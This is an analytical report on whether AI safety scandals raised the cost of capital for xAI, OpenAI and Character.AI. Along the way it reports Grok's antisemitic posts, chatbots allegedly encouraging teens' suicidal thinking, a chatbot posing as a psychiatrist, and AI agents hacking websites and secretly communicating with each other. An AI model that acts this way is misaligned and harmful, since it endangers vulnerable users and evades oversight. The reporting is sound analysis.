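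Anthropic's riskier borrowing is a fairer comparison. The junior debt on its chips cost about 8.5% in June 2026 and reportedly more than 10% in October. Its $42 billion of chip notes with Broadcom carry 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). xAI paid about two to four percentage points more than these rates, although it borrowed when government bond yields were lower. OpenAI is harder to compare because its partners do much of the borrowing for its data centres, so OpenAI's 6% rate is not what it costs to finance its computing power. Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds to meet its commitments to OpenAI, and a joint venture had borrowed about $10 billion for the first US site, according to *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (The Irish Times, 2025).

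Cash burn probably explains most of what remains. 9fin noted that lenders in 2025 saw projections of xAI burning $13 billion that year. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, more than half of it from advertising on X. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Relative to revenue, xAI's loss was about 60 times as large. But burn can't explain everything, because OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a year when it got its credit line.

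Financial reputation did play a part. Three bond investors told Tracy and colleagues that they had turned the deal down. One cited xAI's lack of profits and of a credit rating, and was especially wary because of Musk's record as a borrower. The banks that had lent him $13 billion to buy Twitter were stuck with the debt for two years. Musk's record wasn't decisive on its own, since SpaceX, which he also controls, borrowed on ordinary terms.

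The antisemitic posts can't explain the 12.5% interest rate, because lenders agreed to it before the posts appeared. Grok had already brought up "white genocide" in South Africa repeatedly in unrelated conversations in May 2025, so lenders could have included a small premium for bad behaviour from the start. But none of the investors' reported objections concerned the chatbot.

### Whether the rate moved after July 2025

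In its accounts, SpaceX valued xAI's $3 billion of fixed-rate notes at $3.17 billion at the end of 2025, or 105.8 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price who held the notes until 2030 would earn about 10.9% a year, compared with 12.5% at issue. If lenders had come to see xAI as a riskier borrower, they would have paid less for the notes, and the yield would have risen.

Junk bond yields in general also fell in those months, but probably by less than xAI's. xAI had also raised a lot of equity, which makes lenders safer. A valuation six months after the sale might not reflect a short-lived drop in July. Still, if the posts made xAI's debt more expensive, other factors had more than offset the increase by the end of the year.

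xAI's first chip lease, in November, gives a glimpse of what it paid on new debt after the posts. SpaceX's accounts show $66 million of interest to related parties for 2025, apparently all on this deal. On $4.5 billion of debt that was at most two months old, that works out at nearly 9% a year or more. The rate is probably lower than in June, but the lender had chips as collateral and was hardly a stranger. Ben's Bites' *Draft IPO prospectus*, a digest of a report by The Information, names Valor, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board.

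The notes rose further after the merger, jumping about three points to 117 cents on 2 March 2026 after news that xAI would repay them early, according to Rooprai. That price reflected the penalty xAI would owe for early repayment, so it can't be used to judge the image scandal's effect.

The refinancing is the best evidence in this case that xAI's interest rate depended on its finances and not on Grok's behavior. SpaceX borrowed $20 billion from five large banks and used it to repay all $17.5 billion of X's and xAI's debt. The effective rate was 4.58%, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. Repaying xAI's $5 billion early cost $739 million in penalties, about two years' worth of the interest it saved. Grok had the same owner as before and was still under investigation for the images, but lenders now had a claim on a profitable satellite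 internet business, with $4.4 billion of operating income in 2025.

The bridge loan was short-term, however, and the banks wanted to win work on the IPO. The bonds SpaceX sold in June 2026, after listing, are a better guide to the terms ordinary lenders wanted. SpaceX borrowed $25 billion at rates between 5.35% and 6.65%, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*. The Standard reported that the ten-year bonds yielded about 0.4 percentage points more than similarly rated debt. If that premium applied to the whole $25 billion, it would cost SpaceX about $100 million a year.

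Grok could account for some of that premium, but other causes are more likely. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the rating agency Fitch regarded SpaceX's dependence on Musk as a constraint on its rating. The bonds then weakened until they traded much like Oracle's, which have a similar rating. Oracle has borrowed heavily for AI data centres and has no chatbot scandal, so bondholders seem to have been worried about the spending rather than Grok.

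### Who bought and who was harmed

Some of the demand for xAI's shares comes from Musk's other companies. Besides SpaceX's $2 billion, Tesla committed about $2 billion to the January round, according to Sacra, even though a proposal to invest in xAI did not get enough votes from Tesla's shareholders in November. Because Musk runs both companies, a scandal at xAI was unlikely to deter Tesla from investing.

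Suppliers and business partners also had commercial reasons to invest. Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion, and the chip-leasing plan involved spending around $20 billion on its products. If the investment made that sale possible, Nvidia could lose the full $2 billion and still profit overall, provided its margin on the chips exceeded 10%. Cisco, which sells networking equipment, invested too. Humain, a Saudi AI company that is building data centres with xAI, invested $3 billion, according to Sacra. Tesla, Nvidia and Humain together could account for $7 billion of the $20 billion raised.

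Neither control nor chip sales explains why Fidelity, Baron Capital or StepStone took part. These firms invest other people's money and could have bought shares in another lab. xAI didn't publish how much they invested. Commitments made in November could explain why they stayed in January, but not why they were willing to invest four months after the antisemitic posts. The simplest explanation is that they expected the posts to do little harm to xAI's business.

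They seem to have been right. Advertising revenue rose from $1.73 billion in 2024 to $1.84 billion in 2025, and revenue from AI products and computing rose from $0.89 billion to $1.36 billion. The US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the same month as the antisemitic posts. Companies that rent xAI's chips also have little reason to care what Grok posts. In May 2026 Anthropic, a direct rival, agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, about five times the AI business's average monthly revenue in 2025.

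This fits the pattern in other industries, where companies that harm third parties lose roughly what they pay in legal penalties. Investors would have had to expect about $2.3 billion in fines, damages and lost profit from the image scandal to justify cutting a $230 billion valuation by even 1%. Several countries restricted Grok, but $2.3 billion was 72% of the AI business's 2025 revenue. Investors could have estimated the scandal's cost sensibly and still paid nearly the same price.

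### How large a penalty could have stayed hidden

The case rules out the claim that scandals like these shut a lab out of the capital markets. Some outside investors bought shares within months of the antisemitic posts, and banks refinanced xAI's debt within months of the images. The case is much less informative about smaller effects. If the images had cut xAI's pre-money valuation by a tenth, from $210 billion to $189 billion, raising $20 billion would have cost existing owners only an extra 0.9% of the company, or about $1.8 billion. Nobody comparing the rounds would have noticed the cut, since the valuation had risen by $30 billion between September and November.

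A higher interest rate on the debt would have been easier to detect but less important. One extra percentage point on $5 billion is $50 million a year, or 0.4% of the cash xAI expected to burn in 2025. Lenders would have had to refuse to lend, or charge many points more, to change what the company could build.

xAI is also an unusual lab to generalise from, because its owner could fall back on the money of a rocket company and a car maker. OpenAI and Anthropic have rich backers, but no sister company under the same control that could buy them outright at a price their own chief executive helped set. After a comparable scandal they would need outsiders to put up nearly all the new money, at a price agreed after the news broke, and xAI raised very little money on those terms.

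## Chatbot-linked deaths: OpenAI and Character.AI compared

Most of Grok's victims had no dealings with xAI. By contrast, families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the deaths of people who used their products. Studies of other industries suggest that harming customers costs a company more than harming strangers. Yet OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026, while Character.AI spent a year looking for a buyer or new funding and filed for bankruptcy that October. The lawsuits seem to have deterred investors from Character.AI, but it was losing so much money that it might well have failed without the lawsuits.

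| | OpenAI | Character.AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First lawsuit over a user's death | August 2025 | October 2024 |
| Last funding round before it | $40bn at $300bn (March 2025) | $150m at $1bn (March 2023) |
| Monthly revenue | About $2bn (March 2026) | $5.3m at its peak |
| Largest known funding round since | $122bn at $852bn | None |

### OpenAI's price before and after the lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged the suicidal thinking of their 16-year-old son, Adam, in the months before he died. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her.

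Early that October, five weeks after the Raine lawsuit, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. News of talks at that price had come out in early August, before the Raines sued, so the sale shows only that the buyers didn't insist on a lower price afterwards. OpenAI had allowed staff to sell up to $10.3 billion, and more than a third of that went unsold. Press reports at the time said staff wanted to keep their shares. Nervous buyers are another possible explanation, but that fits less well with a price that didn't fall.

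SoftBank's investment is even less informative. SoftBank paid OpenAI the last $22.5 billion of its commitment in December, when at least nine suits were pending, but it had agreed to the price in March. By December the shares were worth far more than that price, so SoftBank had a strong reason to complete the purchase.

The 2026 round is better evidence, because OpenAI and its investors agreed the price after the lawsuits. OpenAI announced $110 billion in February and closed the round at $122 billion on 31 March. The pre-money valuation was $730 billion, 46% above October's price. Adding the $122 billion raised gives the $852 billion post-money figure in the Philadelphia Inquirer. However, Amazon had promised $50 billion, $35 billion of it conditionally, and Nvidia and SoftBank had promised $30 billion each. Together that was 90% of the round, and all three companies had other reasons to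 keep OpenAI growing, because Amazon and Nvidia supply it with computing power and SoftBank was already a large shareholder. The remaining $12 billion is still a large sum from investors who could have put their money elsewhere.

The lawsuits may have lowered OpenAI's valuation a little. To take 1% off $730 billion, investors would have to expect the lawsuits to cost $7.3 billion. Settlements in such cases are usually confidential, but at an assumed $10 million each, it would take 730 settlements to reach that total. Still, investors couldn't assume that the number of lawsuits would stay in single figures. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed them, but it suggests that many more families could sue.

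As at xAI, a larger penalty could have gone undetected. If the lawsuits had cut the pre-money valuation by a tenth, from $811 billion to $730 billion, the round would have diluted existing owners by 14.3% instead of 13.1%, a difference worth more than $10 billion.

### Character.AI's lawsuits

Character.AI had no revenue when it raised its $150 million from a group led by the venture capital firm a16z, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Google also hired about a fifth of the staff. Character.AI stopped trying to build leading models and concentrated on its app. Its interim chief executive said the deal had left it with enough money for 18 months and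 that it planned to raise venture capital later, according to Capital Brief.

Megan Garcia filed the first death lawsuit that October, about two months after the founders left. She blamed the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, on his intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead, rejecting for the time being the argument that the chatbot's output was protected speech (OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). Other families sued too, and lawyers filed three new complaints within two days in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

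On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). In January 2026 the company and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the families' suits (Fortune, 2026), without admitting wrongdoing. The settlements did not bind state governments, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

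Character.AI needed new money just as its legal problems were growing, and it had lost the investors most likely to help. According to AINews, Google's deal had bought out the venture capital firms and left employees owning the company. Those firms had already taken their profit and, unlike xAI's existing shareholders, had no stakes to protect by investing more.

### The investors who declined

AINews reported that in August 2025 Character.AI was considering whether to sell the company or raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. It hired an investment bank that month to pursue both options. The bank approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which the company judged it couldn't act on.

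Adam Dunayer, the banker who took over Character.AI's search for a buyer in September 2026, wrote in a court declaration that the company and the earlier bank heard "consistent feedback" that the product and its engaged users were impressive, but that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). An overhang means possible costs from lawsuits and regulators that nobody can yet estimate.

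This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI company lost access to capital because of a safety scandal. Dunayer gives an approximate number of refusals and a reason for them.

Dunayer's account calls for caution, though. He was passing on what another bank had heard, and none of the 28 parties has explained its decision in public. He was also trying to persuade the judge to allow a quick auction, which is easier to justify if the company has already searched widely. Investors also often give a polite reason for turning a company down, and citing lawsuits, particularly while praising the product, is kinder than saying that the business loses money and its founders have left.

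The declaration doesn't distinguish buyers from investors, either. A buyer of a whole company takes on all of its legal problems, but an investor with a minority stake can lose only the money they put in, so the lawsuits may have deterred buyers more than investors.

### How lawsuits can make funding impossible

A scandal normally lowers the price at which a company can sell shares. If the expected legal claims are large compared with the company, investors may refuse to buy at any price.

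Suppose a company needs $50 million, and with that money its business would be worth $120 million. An investor should accept 42% of the shares (50/120) in return. Now suppose the company also owes $80 million to people it has harmed. Those people must be paid before shareholders, which leaves only $40 million for all the shareholders. An investor who received every share would still be paying $50 million for something worth $40 million. Economists call this debt overhang. The company can't raise the money, even though the investment would make the business more valuable, because too much of the gain would go to the people with claims.

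The size of real claims is uncertain, and nobody has published an estimate for Character.AI. The company had more than $50 million in debts when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Rijo reported that it listed Pennsylvania and Kentucky among its 20 largest unsecured creditors, meaning creditors with no collateral. Claims of $80 million would have lowered the price of a company that hoped to be worth $1 billion by about 8%, and would have destroyed it only once the business was worth little.

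OpenAI is far from that point, since claims of $7.3 billion would still leave its shareholders with 99% of a $730 billion company. The same accusation can therefore slightly lower one company's share price and leave another company unable to sell shares at all.

### The bankruptcy auction

Bankruptcy gives a rough test of whether the lawsuits were what kept buyers away. A US court can let a buyer take a bankrupt company's assets free of most old claims, which stay with the company. If the lawsuits were the main obstacle, buyers should have appeared once Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

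An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs signed a contract on 16 November to buy Character.AI's app for $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Competition at the bankruptcy auction then raised its bid to more than $32 million, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder. According to the company's statement, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims.

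In early December the court had not yet approved either sale. The hearing dates were 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

Several parties bid, which fits Dunayer's account, but the low price and the court's deadline may also have drawn them. The two winning bids total about $52 million, or 5% of the 2023 valuation, so the business was clearly not worth $1 billion even without most of the old claims.

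Regulators also remained involved. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone taking over the platform and its users' data. The draft sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The new owner won't receive the accounts of under-18s, and states can still sue it over what the chatbots do in the future.

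By the time of the auction, Character.AI had also lost 66 of its 86 employees to Disney (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Disney expected to spend about $180 million on their pay and retention over three years, nine times the $20 million it offered for the company (Rijo (2026), in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*).

That choice is surprising for Disney. According to a complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General, it had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that the chatbots could be "sexually exploitive" and were damaging its reputation. Disney evidently objected to the product rather than to the engineers who built it. A buyer that can hire a lab's staff and license its technology can get most of what it wants while leaving the lawsuits with the old shareholders.

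Death lawsuits didn't stop Disney from agreeing to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in December 2025, more than three months after the Raines sued the company. The plan fell through the following March because OpenAI was closing its video app, where Disney's characters were supposed to appear.

### What sank Character.AI

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a court declaration. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes the figures from a report by the news site 404 Media. The 2026 costs below are averages for January to August.

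| Item | $ million a month |
| --- | --- |
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, 2026 | 7.0 |
| Pay and benefits, 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Even in its best month, the company's revenue would not have covered its computing bill at 2026 prices, after two years of cuts. If it had earned that much every month and paid only for computing and staff, it would still have lost $4.2 million a month, or about $50 million a year.

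The figures also put a rough limit on the legal bills. If August's costs were close to the average for the year, computing and pay came to $9.5 million. Revenue was no more than $5.3 million, so a loss of $9 million leaves at most about $5 million for everything else, including lawyers. Legal costs could therefore have been a large part of the loss, but not all of it. This estimate excludes settlements the company had agreed to but not yet paid. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

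Character.AI's founders left before the first death lawsuit, so the lawsuits can't have caused their departure. Losing them probably did lasting damage to the company. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion when it had no revenue because they were betting on its founders and its models, and after August 2024 it had neither. An app built on other companies' models and earning a few million dollars a month would have been hard to sell at $1 billion even with a spotless safety record.

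The effect of losing young users is harder to judge. In 2024 most Character.AI users were between 13 and 25, according to Capital Brief, so the company depended heavily on the age group at the centre of the lawsuits. But when it restricted under-18s, its chief executive at the time said they made up less than a tenth of users. That figure relied on the ages users gave, and children often lie about their age. The number of monthly users doesn't seem to have collapsed. State officials still put it above 20 million in October 2026 (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)), about the same as two years earlier, though they may have been repeating an old figure.

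Teenagers who used Character.AI for free also cost the company money, since every reply uses computing power. Removing these users could have reduced losses while the company relied on subscriptions. It would have done more financial harm after mid-2025, when Character.AI began showing advertisements in the app and needed a large audience.

The remaining cause is the lack of new funding. The company was losing $8.5 million a month, or $102 million a year. To raise a year's funding, its owners would have had to give up 9% of the company at the $1 billion valuation it had hoped for, or half at a valuation of $100 million. Since the business showed no sign of becoming profitable, they would have had to raise as much again a year later. Investors who would have paid $100 million for the company therefore had good reason not to invest.

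Character.AI's weak business was probably the main cause of its collapse, and the lawsuits probably determined when and how it happened. Without the lawsuits, the company might have found a larger buyer in 2025, when it still had its staff and its young users, and that buyer could have absorbed its losses for a while.

OpenAI loses far more money than Character.AI. Koebler argues that the large labs differ from Character.AI because they can keep raising cash or subsidise AI with advertising. That's true, but investors had reasons to treat the two companies differently. OpenAI reportedly burned about $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, or roughly 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. Character.AI was losing at least $1.50 for each dollar. OpenAI's revenue had more than tripled in a year, while Character.AI's subscription revenue had at times fallen to less than half its peak.

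### Whether harming users cost more

Character.AI's collapse gives the counterparty theory little support, though it at first seems to confirm the theory, especially when compared with xAI's rising valuation.

Character.AI's users complained, and many looked for alternatives, mostly because they thought the product had become worse rather than dangerous. 404 Media found hundreds of posts on the app's Reddit forum saying it had become useless, and blamed the decline on both running costs and pressure from regulators. Some of these users may have left because the company was trying to make the app safer.

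Investors didn't report a loss of trust either. According to Dunayer, they admired the user base and worried about lawsuits and regulators. They therefore mostly feared a legal penalty, not a reputational one. Harm to users still mattered because it gave families grounds to sue and states grounds to intervene, but this mechanism differs from the one in the theory.

ChatGPT kept growing after the Raines sued OpenAI, from about 700 million weekly users at the time of the lawsuit to about 900 million six months later. Some people may have left or never signed up because of the deaths, but too few to stop the growth. Most users probably don't think they are at risk.

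If the theory is right, investors should have marked down both companies by more than the expected cost of the lawsuits. Any markdown at OpenAI was too small to see. Nobody can tell whether investors marked down Character.AI this much, because no price between the 2023 round and the auction shows how much value the lawsuits removed. These results don't refute the theory, but they aren't good evidence for it either.

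Size explains more of the difference. A $10 million settlement would use up nearly two months of Character.AI's revenue at its peak, but OpenAI earns that much in under four hours. OpenAI also depends less on the kinds of users allegedly harmed. It could add parental controls and restrict what teenagers see while still selling to adults and to businesses, which supplied more than 40% of its revenue by March 2026. Character.AI had one app, and making it safer meant giving up part of its audience.

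### Closer comparisons

OpenAI and Character.AI differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Size, growth, the departure of Character.AI's founders and the type of product all favored OpenAI, so any of them could explain its success. Character.AI also attracts attention partly because it failed. A companion app that faced a lawsuit, settled quietly and raised money again would get much less coverage.

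Inflection, another chatbot company, helps separate the effect of the Character.AI founders' departure from that of the lawsuits. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of about $4 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection faced no lawsuits over deaths, yet it soon stopped competing for consumers and turned to selling AI to businesses. It didn't go bankrupt, but its retreat suggests that a consumer chatbot company struggles after its founders leave for a technology giant, even without a scandal.

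Google, a much larger company, was a defendant in several of the same lawsuits and agreed to settle them together with Character.AI. In February 2026, a month after the settlement news, its parent Alphabet sold 100-year bonds, while Character.AI couldn't get funding for even one more year. Google's share of the blame may have been smaller, since the families mainly accused it of supporting and profiting from a product that another company ran. But Alphabet is so large that its lenders would have had little reason to worry even if Google had been liable for every claim against Character.AI.

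## Fundraising after safety researchers resigned

When a researcher resigns and warns of catastrophe, investors have no legal claim whose cost they can estimate, as they do when a family sues. The best-known departures from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023 all came within five months of a large share sale, and each sale valued the company more highly than the one before. OpenAI's autumn 2026 round, which was first reported a week after a widely read resignation, was the least successful. By December, OpenAI had raised about $11 billion of the $30 billion it first wanted, but the investors who held back complained about its finances, not safety.

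| Departure | Next large share sale | Days between | Valuation since the previous sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman, fired by OpenAI's board and reinstated, November 2023 | OpenAI staff shares, February 2024 | About 90 | $29bn to about $86bn (+197%) |
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | OpenAI round, October 2024 | About 140 | $86bn to $157bn (+83%) |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic round, February 2026 | 3 | $350bn to $380bn (+9%) |
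| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI round, first part, November 2026 | 59 | $852bn to $1.25tn (+47%) |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, by early October 2026 | The same | About a month | The same |

The last column includes growth from before the resignations. The 83% rise in 2024 happened over more than seven months, and Sutskever and Leike were still at OpenAI for the first three. The five rows cover only four sales. Coxon had worked at OpenAI but resigned from Anthropic, whose own next sale was its IPO in November. The OpenAI round can therefore only reflect how investors reacted to his warning about the industry.

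### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board never said that the dispute was about safety, though many people assumed it was. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

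Before Altman's dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging a tender offer for staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead, and press reports in February 2024 put the valuation at $80 billion or more. This is better evidence than most, because investors had named a price before the crisis and could have withdrawn or insisted on a lower one. However, they had feared losing Altman and the staff, and by the time they paid, both were staying and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

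The departures of May 2024 were more clearly about safety. Leike and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led a team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. The news site Vox then revealed that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice, which had probably limited what investors heard from former staff.

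OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at roughly double its February valuation, according to Mathews (2024) in *IT'S OFFICIAL*. Chief technology officer Mira Murati and two research leaders had announced their departures a week earlier, but this apparently didn't stop the deal.

The investors got unusual protection. According to press reports, they could ask for their money back if OpenAI failed to become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. That change would weaken the nonprofit board's power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive again, as it had in November 2023. It would also remove a cap on investors' profits, so the clause can't be attributed to the crisis alone. Still, the $157 billion valuation does not reflect this concession.

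### Three days before Anthropic's $30 billion

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. He wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other crises. He also wrote that he had found it hard to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failure. Anthropic announced its $30 billion funding round on 12 February.

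Three days is too short for investors to have negotiated the price in response. According to press reports in early January, investors were already signing terms at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, and adding the $30 billion raised gives the $380 billion in the table. The round shows only that no major investor publicly pulled out at the last minute over a fairly general warning.

### September 2026

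Coxon's warning was more specific and drew much more attention. The 27-year-old was not strictly a safety researcher, since he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he considered the labs' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and private companies should not be making that decision alone.

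Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. His statement arguably mattered more to investors than the resignation, because he was a senior employee who was staying.

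The public was also worried about AI agents that week. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, describes a string of incidents in which groups of agents had hacked websites and secretly communicated with one another. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing its most advanced work. If investors reacted that month, they could have been responding to the incidents or the proposed slowdown rather than to Coxon.

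Ma reports that in an interview on 11 September, Altman gave safety as the reason this was an "ill-advised moment to go public". When asked about the date, he ruled out going public in 2026.

Private investors did not seem to share his caution. On 15 September the Financial Times reported that large investors had approached OpenAI about a round at around $1.2 trillion. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, and describes that as roughly double its last valuation of $730 billion. But $730 billion was a pre-money figure, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion after the March round closed. It was asking for 76% more than that, and the investors were offering 41% more.

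The investors may have settled on $1.2 trillion before Coxon resigned, but nobody reported that they withdrew or reduced the offer in the following week.

### The round that shrank

OpenAI did not get its price, and it had trouble finding buyers even at a lower one.

| Date | Money | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-September | – | Investors offer $1.2tn, OpenAI wants $1.5tn |
| September | OpenAI seeks $30bn | $1.4tn or more |
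| Late October | OpenAI seeks $30bn | $1.25tn |
| 30 October | OpenAI seeks about $20bn | $1.25tn |
| 6 November | OpenAI receives $11bn | $1.25tn |
| 1 December | Round still open | $1.25tn |

The first $11 billion of OpenAI's funding round closed 59 days after Coxon resigned, with SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund MGX among the investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). On 12 November, a social media post citing CNBC put the total at $15 billion; the post was carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December and said OpenAI had given investors more time to commit.

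David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned while this was going on. Digital Market Reports reported in October that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. OpenAI had also just shelved a new model after safety tests. The timing is consistent with safety concerns having lowered OpenAI's valuation by $150 billion to $250 billion, but timing alone doesn't establish that they did.

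OpenAI's valuation fell only relative to what the company had asked for. Investors' first reported offer was $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI sold at 4% above that. The drop from the asking price mostly shows that OpenAI had been optimistic, though opening offers are usually low, so some investors may still have come to think less of the company.

OpenAI's finances are also more than enough to explain the cut in its asking price. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. The revenue figure fell by more than a quarter, while the asking price fell by 11% to 17%, depending on which starting price is right. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter. Investors complained to the Financial Times that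 its accounts were opaque and that it was spending cash too quickly. These blunt complaints are easier to believe than the polite refusals that Character.AI received.

AI shares were falling at the same time. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 30 October the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its 6 October record, and that some investors had reduced their commitments to OpenAI because of the sell-off. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to many of the same investors.

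Safety concerns could still have affected fundraising indirectly. Landymore attributes the weakness of AI shares partly to fear of tougher regulation after the Democrats won November's midterm elections, and September's warnings may have made such regulation more likely. But OpenAI had cut its price and target before the vote. Investors may already have been worried about regulation in October, though none is reported to have given it as a reason for investing less.

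OpenAI kept its valuation at $1.25 trillion but couldn't sell all the shares it was offering, so the price was too high for that amount. It could probably have raised the full $20 billion at a lower valuation, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion. The unchanged valuation therefore hid a drop in the price investors would pay for the full offering, but the evidence points to OpenAI's finances and the market as the causes.

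Some investors wanted more than a financial return. SoftBank was protecting a large existing stake. Dina reports that the deal with the Emirati investors would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region, which would presumably bring business to the Emirates. The venture firms Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to take part. Their plans are better evidence that the warnings did not put off ordinary investors.

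### Whether safety delayed OpenAI's IPO

A safety concern can cost a company money by delaying a share sale, even if it doesn't lower the price of the shares. The postponed IPO is the best candidate for this effect, but the delay began well before September.

In June the New York Times had already reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) gives three explanations for that date. The first was that Altman reportedly wanted to hold out for a $1 trillion valuation. The second came from the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, once it was ready. The third was safety. According to Ma, OpenAI was also watching SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its June IPO and then quickly tumbled, and the war with Iran had unsettled markets.

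OpenAI's revenue figures suggest another possible motive for Altman's decision, though no report connects the two. OpenAI was about to tell investors that its annualised revenue was nearly $20 billion lower than they thought, so it would have had good reason not to publish a prospectus that month. Altman also gave up little by citing safety, since the date had already slipped. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wonders whether it is easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns.

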